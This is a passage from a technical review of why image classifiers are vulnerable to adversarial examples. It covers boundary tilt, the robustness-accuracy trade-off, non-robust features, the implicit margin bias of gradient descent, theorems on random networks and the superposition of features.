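They then trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. The deviation angle was about 4° with the strongest penalty and about 83° with the weakest. By the formula above, the boundary passes about eight times closer to the class averages with the weakest penalty than with the strongest. Leaning improved accuracy on test digits up to the middle setting, where the error was lowest. At the three weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the weights came to look like random noise. The extra leaning at these settings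 made the classifier both less accurate and easier to fool.

Choosing the penalty for the best test accuracy did not always prevent the extreme lean. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel by its spread before training, a common step, the test error fell to 1.2% but the deviation angle was over 85°. For a pixel with a spread of 0.001, rescaling divides its values by 0.001, so a weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel acts like a weight of 1,000 on the original but is penalized only as a weight of 1. After whitening, another standard step that gives all the main directions of variation an equal spread, the test error was 1.5% and the angle rounded to 90°. That result was partly due to rounding errors, which had created slight variation in directions that should have had none.

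Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting also makes deep networks fragile, because the changes that fool them look like faint noise too. This resemblance is weak evidence, since the most accurate boundary available can also lie close to the data.

### Adding up weak cues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a problem of this kind. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong cue equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak cues equals ηy plus zero-mean noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

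When η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak cue matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 weak cues also has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong cue is right only 95% of the time, so anyone who judges classifiers by test accuracy will prefer the average.

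An attacker who shifts every weak cue by 0.06 against the label moves their expected average from 0.03y to −0.03y and cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%, even though each shift is only 6% of one cue's normal variation. A shift of 0.03 would only bring the average score to zero, as in the earlier table of fading evidence, but a shift of 0.06 gives the weak cues the same distribution they have in the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong cue keeps its 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

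Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off, whether it is linear or not. If its accuracy on ordinary inputs is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy against an attacker who can change every input by 2η is at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the limit under attack is also 95%, which a classifier achieves by using only the strong cue.

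The proof considers an attacker who always shifts the weak cues by 2η against the label.

1. Suppose the label is +1 and the strong cue is right, which happens with probability p. After the attack, the strong cue indicates +1 and the weak cues indicate −1.
2. An unaltered input with label −1 looks just the same when its strong cue is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. The classifier cannot tell the two apart. If it answers +1 with probability s, this adds ps to its accuracy under attack and (1 − p)s to its ordinary error.
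3. Now suppose the label is +1 and the strong cue is wrong. After the attack, all the cues indicate −1, as they do for most unaltered inputs with label −1. If the classifier answers +1 here with probability t, this adds (1 − p)t to its accuracy under attack and pt to its ordinary error.
4. The same reasoning applies with the labels exchanged. In every case the gain under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error that comes with it, and adding up the cases gives the theorem.

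The theorem covers even the best possible classifier, so more data would not help. Ordinary training also leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues show that if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a linear support vector machine trained on unlimited data is over 99% accurate on ordinary inputs and less than 1% accurate under attack. The machine gives the weak cues equal weight, and their sum is right so often that the strong cue has almost no influence.

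Real digits show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, and ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little correlation to the label. They also trained classifiers on only the most correlated pixels. Beyond a certain point, adding less correlated pixels made the classifier more accurate on ordinary digits but less accurate under attack. Some weak correlations are accidents of a limited sample, and training gives weight to these as well as to real ones, so overfitting and reliance on weak cues can occur together.

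The theorem assumes that the strong cue is sometimes wrong. If it were always right (p = 1), a classifier could be perfect on both ordinary and attacked inputs. People seem to recognise most objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that many real tasks have such cues. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives another reason for caution about such simple models. On a problem with bell-shaped classes, a classifier trained on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker had altered could still reach perfect test accuracy, which does not happen with real photographs.

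### When leaning pays

The most accurate boundary between two bell-shaped classes shows how the boundary's lean is connected to weak cues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses two such classes with opposite averages and the same spread. If the input values vary independently, the best weight for each is proportional to its average in the positive class divided by its variance. An input whose average differs only slightly between the classes can therefore get a large weight if its variance is small enough.

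Suppose one input averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best weights are 1/1² = 1 for the first input and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for the second.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from a class average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 1 and 0.1 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Most accurate | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 0.125 |

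The more accurate classifier has a deviation angle of 83°, about the same as that of the most overfitted support vector machine on the 3s and 7s, but it has not overfitted. Reducing the angle would make it less accurate.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier measures differences relative to the spread of the data, while a change of 0.1 counts the same toward the attacker's limit in every direction. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, their model is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. They also describe a problem where training with standard losses leads to a fragile boundary even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

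### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether deep networks rely on such cues, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation remains after the most damaging change within the budget. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its correlation with the correct label negative. The weak cues in the Tsipras model are non-robust, and the strong cue is robust.

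Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class and alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered photograph with the target class. A picture of a dog that the network now calls a cat is labelled "cat", though to a person it is still plainly a dog.
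4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network learned enough from the alterations to classify ordinary photographs far better than the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that the alterations did not only exploit quirks of the first network.

| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
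|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs grouped into a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds. The last row is the stricter test. With random targets, the visible content of a picture barely predicts its label. If every dog is instead labelled as the same other class, the visible content predicts the label perfectly during training, but a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network could classify those photographs correctly only by using patterns that the alterations had added.

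Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes often work by altering patterns that predict the label, at least in the collection the photographs come from. This would also explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, since separately trained networks would learn many of the same patterns. Network designs that learned more from the relabelled photographs were also easier to fool with examples made for the first network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the finding to medical images.

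### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Gabriel Goh pointed out in 2019 that the alterations might also carry traces of visible features. He found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy when the targets were random. This leakage cannot explain the result when the targets were fixed, because the visible features then point to the wrong answer.

Preetum Nakkiran argued the same year that some adversarial examples are bugs. He built examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable, not that every attack uses them.

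In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary adversarial examples with their target labels gave accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. Training on examples designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. After flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes of the kinds used in training, the ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to the correct label.

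They then estimated how common each kind is by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' average output. If the output barely changed, they counted the example as a bug. When each pixel could change by 3 of the 255 brightness steps, about 40% of successful attacks changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between two natural photographs of the classes concerned. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Bugs thus seem to be most common among the smallest attacks. The estimate depends on all the copies learning the same predictive patterns, so a real pattern would count as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it.

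A later replication only partly supported another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They had rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, one trained on attacked inputs. A network trained normally on the rebuilt photographs was fairly robust, which they took as evidence that the weakness lies partly in the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network was 42.2% accurate against changes of 3 brightness steps, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. Against changes of 8 steps, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacked inputs. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had again learned non-robust features from the rebuilt photographs. Features depend on both what an image contains and how a network processes it, so editing the data does not reliably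 remove them.

In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues argued that non-robust features should not count as real features of the data, because they are useful to networks that learn from labels but not to networks trained with other objectives. That would make them shortcuts to a particular set of labels, but the relabelling result would still hold, since most classifiers learn from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to the overlap between features when a network stores more of them than a layer has dimensions.

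Non-robust features help on average, but they can also cause mistakes on individual pictures when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs that robust networks classify better than standard ones do, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks.

### Which margin gradient descent maximises

The perceptron rule stops at the first separating hyperplane it finds, but gradient descent on the logistic loss continues, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weight vector approaches the one with the largest value of

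smallest y(w·x) / ‖w‖₂ over the training examples.

Gradient descent finds the largest Euclidean margin, as does a support vector machine that must classify every training example correctly. The result does not depend on the starting weights or the step size, as long as the steps are small enough. If the bias is treated as the weight of an extra constant input, as in the perceptron rule, gradient descent maximises the margin in the space that includes this input, which can give a slightly different boundary.

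When y(w·x) is large for an example, the loss and its gradient are both close to e^(−y(w·x)). If this value is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to determine nearly all of each step, which adds multiples of those examples to the weights.

If all the weights start at zero and the classes are the same size, every example contributes equally to the first step of gradient descent, and the weight vector points from one class average to the other. The deviation angle is therefore zero at first and grows later, as training fits the examples nearest the boundary. Training approaches the largest margin slowly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the shortfall that remains after a thousand steps means training for roughly a million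 in total.

Maximising the margin places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. A few odd examples can make even that distance small, and the boundary can then lie close to most of the data. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images, the classifier with the largest margin leaned by 87°. It separated every training image, but the average image lay very close to the boundary.

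Continued training also makes a network more confident in the mistakes it still makes. In a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% after 50 passes through the data to 8.9% after 4,000. Over the same period, the loss on those photographs rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because, as its weights grew, the network gave higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

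### A large margin in one norm can be small in another

Gradient descent is a steepest descent method. Each such method takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, and the methods differ in the norm used to measure size. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that on separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, each method maximises the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is that method's norm. By the dual-norm rule in the previous section, each method therefore protects best against a different kind of attack.

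| Training method | Norm of the weights | Attack it resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Straight-line length | Limited straight-line length |
| Coordinate descent, which changes the one weight with the steepest slope | Sum of absolute weights | Limited change to any single input |
| Sign descent, which changes all weights by the same amount | Largest absolute weight | Limited sum of absolute changes |

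A version of the Tsipras model without noise shows how much the choice of training algorithm can matter. In this version, the strong cue always equals y, each of the 10,000 weak cues always equals 0.03y, and the classifier has no bias term. Gradient descent gives each cue a weight proportional to its size, 1 for the strong cue and 0.03 for each weak one. Coordinate descent puts all the weight on the strong cue.

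| Classifier | Euclidean distance to the boundary | Change per input that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √(1 + 9) = 3.16 | 10/301 = 0.033 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on ordinary examples. The gradient descent boundary is three times as far from the data as the other classifier's in straight-line distance, but an attacker who can change every input feature needs only a thirtieth as much change per feature to cross it.

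Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar conflict for curved boundaries, where no single boundary is best for every norm. Their two classes lie on two spheres with the same centre. With radii of 1 and 2, the best boundary against attacks limited in straight-line distance is a sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 from both classes. The best boundary against attacks limited in how much they change each input passes much closer to the inner sphere in places. In 10,000 dimensions, the straight-line gap there is about 0.017, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

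The boundary is harder to predict for other training methods. AdaGrad adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and Gunasekar and colleagues show that the boundary it approaches can depend on the starting weights and step size. Adam, a popular method that also adjusts step sizes this way, did not approach the largest Euclidean margin in a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the results on steepest descent to homogeneous neural networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant.

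The training method's norm still matters when the training inputs have been attacked. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) shows this for linear models trained by steepest descent. Among the classifiers that get every attacked training example right with a fixed minimum score, steepest descent approaches the one with the smallest weights, measured in the norm that the method uses. Classifiers that meet this minimum may still differ in how well they resist attacks on new inputs.

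## Why networks with many layers keep the weakness

Extra layers let a network bend its decision boundary, so in principle it could keep the boundary far from the data where a linear classifier cannot. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network with one hidden layer can give different outputs for different training examples while staying constant near each one, which no linear model can do. But the usual loss depends only on the training examples, not on the inputs around them, and the resulting deep networks are nearly as easy to fool as linear classifiers. One explanation is that these networks still behave almost linearly. Another is that each layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

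### A network made of linear pieces

A ReLU network acts as a single weighted sum within each region of its input space. The weights change only when the input crosses into a new region, where a unit switches on or off.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two ReLU units that take a loan applicant's age a and income i, in thousands of dollars:

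approval score = ReLU(−1.7a + i + 3)

extra premium = ReLU(2a − 1.3i + 3)

Suppose an applicant's income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. Only the second unit is on at the start, both are on in the middle, and only the first is on at the end.

| Age | Approval score | Extra premium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 23.3 | stays at 0 | falls from 4 to 2 |
| 23.3 to 26.7 | rises from 0 to 1 | falls from 2 to 0 |
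| 26.7 to 30 | rises from 1 to 2 | stays at 0 |

The gradient is constant within each stretch but gives no information about the next. At age 20 the gradient of the approval score is zero, so it provides no direction for a one-step attack, even though a change of length 0.51 would bring the first unit to its threshold.

Real networks have far more linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three convolutional networks by following the straight line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test photograph. On average, the line crossed about 2,600 pieces in the smallest network and about 14,000 in the largest.

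### The one-step attack on deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are designed to be nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. The gradient of a ReLU does not fade as the score grows, and engineers tune networks with curved units so that the units stay mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. If they are right, the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear classifier, should also work on deep networks.

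"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums and are therefore also piecewise linear. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a single step made a deep maxout network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9%, so the hidden layers helped only a little, and the deep network was more confident in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10 photographs, changes of up to 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15% at 96.6% confidence. The pixel values in those images had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the largest change allowed was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

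The team also took a single image of a 4, varied the size of the step, and plotted the network's ten class scores. The scores changed with step size in straight segments, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of sizes. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers among the reals, since such isolated points would appear and vanish as the step grew.

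### What remains of the linear explanation

The success of a one-step attack is only indirect evidence that a network is linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested linearity directly by computing every linear region on the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed within one if the network were linear over that distance.

The attack direction also crossed more linear regions than a random direction did. For normally trained networks on one of the two image collections tested, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many per unit of distance, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Along the attack direction, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

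The strict form of that assumption is false, but the attack works under a much weaker one. The total change in a score along a straight path is the sum of each piece's length times the score's slope in the direction of travel, so the rest of the gradient does not matter. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and a later piece's gradient equals the original one plus a random vector 2.5 times as long. The gradient has then changed by 250%, but its component along the original direction has typically changed by only 2.5/√10,000, or 2.5%. Real changes in the gradient need not be random in this way, and the 250% figure alone does not show how much of the change affects the attack.

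Attackers can also account for a gradient that changes as the input changes. Projected gradient descent, the standard multi-step attack, takes a small gradient step, moves the result back inside the perturbation budget if necessary, computes the new gradient and repeats.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the claim that networks are "too linear". They could not tell whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or the other way round. Linearity is harmless if the slope is small, because a small change then moves the score only slightly. This leaves a narrower version of the linear explanation: scores change steeply and fairly consistently along certain directions, and the gradient at the original image is a good enough guide to one of them.

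### Why one attack fools several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools networks with a different design or different training data, and they often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. In their explanation, that classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the same data, so changing an input in one direction causes errors in all the networks.

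To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network and gave the digits that fooled it to two simpler classifiers, linear softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network gives a class a high score only when the input is close to a stored template.

| Classifier | Same wrong label as the deep network, all digits that fooled it | Same wrong label, digits that fooled both |
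|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Together, the columns imply that the attack fooled the softmax classifier on about 65% of these digits and the RBF network on about 29%. When the softmax classifier and the deep network both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong labels would match 11% of the time.

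This fits the hypothesis, but some agreement would arise without any linearity. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so different kinds of classifier would tend to make the same mistake. The RBF network is not linear, yet it agreed with the deep network about five times as often as chance would predict. However, it also agreed with softmax regression in 53.6% of cases, which suggested to Goodfellow and colleagues that its behaviour is partly linear. They claimed only that linearity explains a significant share of transfer.

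Averaging several networks is a weak defence because attacks transfer between them. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. The group's error rate was 91.1% under an attack designed for the whole group, and still 87.9% under an attack designed for just one member.

The weak patterns behind the relabelling experiment could also explain transfer. A linear classifier learns such patterns too, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart on natural images.

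### Networks with random weights

A network can be easy to fool before it has learned anything. In a linear classifier with random weights w, the distance from an input x to the boundary is the length of the part of x that lies along w. This is typically about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of components in x. With 10,000 components, a change about 1% as long as x is therefore usually enough to reverse the decision. Several theorems extend this result to networks with many layers and random weights, the kind of weights that training usually starts from.

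Daniely and Shacham proved the first of these theorems in 2020 for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They assumed that each layer is narrower than the previous one. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues and then Bartlett and colleagues replaced this assumption with much weaker limits on width, and showed that a single gradient step is enough to fool the network. They did not settle whether an extremely wide network might be safe.

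Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limits of earlier results. They start from a fixed input with d coordinates and length √d, and take one step along the gradient of the network's output, in the direction that pushes the output toward the opposite sign. As d and the network's width both grow, the probability over the random weights that the sign flips approaches 1, while the step becomes negligible in length compared with the input. The result holds for almost any non-constant, continuous activation function, provided its slope is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

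The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. Montanari and Wu split the first layer's weights into a part that acts on x and a part that does not. Only the first part determines how active each unit is at x, so the second remains as random as before. This lets them calculate how the outputs before and after the step relate. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear everywhere near x, but Montanari and Wu need this only along the gradient. Their theorem thus gives an exact setting in which the weaker form of the linear explanation holds.

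### The extension to convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same weights to the small patch at each position, so their weights are far from independent. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that they too have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the input is a list of positions with d values each, and that reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output.

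1. Rotating the random weights of the first layer does not change their distribution. A random network applied to a fixed input therefore behaves like a random network applied to a randomly rotated input.
2. Reversing the sign of the whole input reverses the sign of the network's output. Exactly half of the rotated inputs therefore get each answer, apart from any with an output of zero.
3. In high dimensions, any set that contains half of all rotations comes close to nearly all the others. Mathematicians call such a result an isoperimetric inequality. Nearly every rotated input therefore has a close neighbour with the opposite answer.

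With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the output is zero or changing the input by at most τ/√(d − 2) times its length can change the output's sign. A 95% guarantee requires τ to be about 10.9. With d = 1,000 values at each position, the bound is then about a third of the input's length at worst, and much less for typical inputs. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, which is too few for the bound to be useful. Daniely also covers ReLU networks of fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. The proof shows that adversarial examples exist but does not give a way to find them.

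Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supply a method and a smaller distance. They show that a single gradient step reverses the output with probability at least 95%, and that for inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, the step is about as short as it can be, on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of the number of inputs. A simplified version of their argument, which uses many tiny steps, needs three facts. With high probability:

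- the output at the original input is at most a in size;
- the gradient there has a length of at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips.

| Theorem | Random network | Main conditions | How to find the example |
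|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Shacham, 2020 | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, each layer narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | Two layers, ReLU or smooth | Width less than exponential in the number of inputs | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021 | Many layers, ReLU | No exponential gap between layer widths | One gradient step |
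| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | None on how fast the width grows | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU | Fixed depth, enough values per position | No method |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Fixed depth, limited growth in width between layers | One gradient step |

Daniely and Mehalel's theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU, although they expect similar methods to work for it. The length of their step also depends on constants they do not specify, so the theorem does not give the smallest successful change for a particular network.

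The theorems show that networks are already oversensitive when training starts, although reversing a random network's output is not strictly a mistake because the network has no correct answers. Training could in principle remove this sensitivity, and results about trained networks are much narrower. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof by Vardi and colleagues that two-layer ReLU networks remain fragile after training if they fit every training example and there are at most √d examples, where d is the number of inputs. For 784-pixel images, the limit is 28 training images.

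### Storing more features than a layer has dimensions

The random-network theorems do not depend on what a network has learned, but another explanation starts from the features that a trained network stores. Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with 20 units has 20 dimensions, so at most 20 directions can be at right angles to each other. If the layer stores more than 20 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

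In the simplest case of superposition, a network stores two features in one dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A ReLU can read the first feature without interference when the second is absent, and another ReLU with its sign reversed can read the second. The readings are wrong only when both features are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as the features become rarer, the share of their variation that the ReLUs miss approaches zero, whereas any purely linear reading misses at least half of each feature's variation. Superposition therefore lets rare features share dimensions with little error, as long as few of them occur together.

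An attacker can make many features occur together. Suppose a layer stores 100 features as directions of length 1, spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. The feature's squared overlap with itself is 1, which leaves 4 for the other 99, an average of about 0.04 each. A typical overlap between two different features is therefore about 0.2, where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction.

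The next layer reads a feature by adding its strength to the strengths of all the other features, each multiplied by its overlap with the feature being read. Suppose the reading unit has a bias of −0.4 to suppress ordinary interference, and some overlaps are 0.2 while the rest are −0.2.

| What the layer contains | Sum | Output after the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two other features at full strength, both with positive overlap | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 |
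| The real feature at full strength | 1 | 0.6 |
| No real feature, but 99 others shifted by 0.05 each | 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the attacker raises each feature whose overlap is positive and lowers each one whose overlap is negative. Each feature moves by at most 5% of full strength, but the unit responds almost exactly as if the missing feature were there. The total shift has a length of 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5, which is half the length of the shift from adding the real feature. The arithmetic is the same as for a linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights. False features in one layer also become inputs to the next, where the same thing can happen again.

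### Changing the overlap in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues introduced this explanation in 2022 and reported that the vulnerability of a toy network more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 units and are trained to reconstruct all 100. The researchers know every feature in advance, so they can measure superposition directly as the number of features stored per dimension.

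They trained 30 such networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks 10% as long as the average input. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so superposition is not the only thing that varies. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because an input with fewer active features leaves fewer ReLUs open to an attack. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair, the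 average overlap in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one.

Even here, vulnerability evidently depends on how the stored features overlap as well as how many there are. It dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, as in the example with one dimension. Networks trained on attacked inputs were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict.

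In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy network to connect superposition with non-robust features. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, with a 30-fold difference in size. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every feature frequency tested. Ordinary networks kept all 100 when features were present 10% or 12% of the time.

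The size of the attacks makes this result less surprising. When features were present 10% of the time, a typical input had a length of nearly 10, so the attack could be about 1 unit long, while a weak feature measured only about 0.2 when present. The attack could therefore create or erase a weak feature, so a network gained little by storing it. The experiment shows that training on attacks can reduce superposition by removing fragile features, but it does not show that the same happens in image classifiers.

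### Evidence from a network trained on photographs

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, a standard network for classifying photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few directions from a large learned set. More superposition should make reconstruction harder. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders made smaller errors on versions of ResNet18 with stronger adversarial training.

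Attacked images also activated more of the learned directions. In the last stage of the network, ordinary photographs activated 126 directions on average. The one-step attack raised this only to 128, but projected gradient descent raised it to 351. An attack that works by slightly changing many overlapping features should have this effect. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activity might use more directions to describe any unfamiliar activity.

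Gorton and Lewis acknowledge a more basic limit of their experiment. They changed the robustness of ResNet18 and then looked for a change in superposition. Showing that superposition causes vulnerability in such a network would require the reverse experiment, which they had no way to run. Shi and colleagues add that other differences between robust and ordinary networks could also affect the autoencoders' errors.

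*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but reached a different answer with a different measure. It counted how many features a layer effectively uses, based on how evenly activity is spread across the learned directions. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce this count. Adversarial training reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but raised it to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

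Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness can come with either more or less superposition, depending on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. Their count depends on how well the autoencoders recover the network's features, and they recommend it for comparisons rather than as a literal number. Until the two measures agree on the same networks, the ResNet18 results only weakly support superposition as the main cause.

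### A task where overlap is the only fault

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could recompute the right answer after every attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because every input is genuine evidence for its class, the weak, fragile patterns described in earlier sections cannot cause the network's mistakes.

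Suppose five classes, A to E, share two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced 72° apart around a circle. Each class's score is the sum of all the evidence, weighted by the cosine of the angle between the two classes. An input with evidence of 1 for A and 0.8 for B gives these scores:

- A: 1 + 0.8 × 0.309 = 1.247
- B: 0.8 + 1 × 0.309 = 1.109

The network correctly answers A. The direction for C lies 72° from B but 144° from A, so evidence for C raises B's score and lowers A's. Raising the evidence for C from 0 to 0.13 changes the scores to 1.142 for A and 1.149 for B. The network now answers B, although the evidence for A and B hasn't changed and A still has the most. Raising the evidence for B instead would take a change of 0.2, at which point A and B would have equal evidence.

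In this network, the best attack from one class to another changes each input in proportion to how much that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the attacks that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The network is linear, so a gradient attack should find roughly this direction whether or not the features overlap, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

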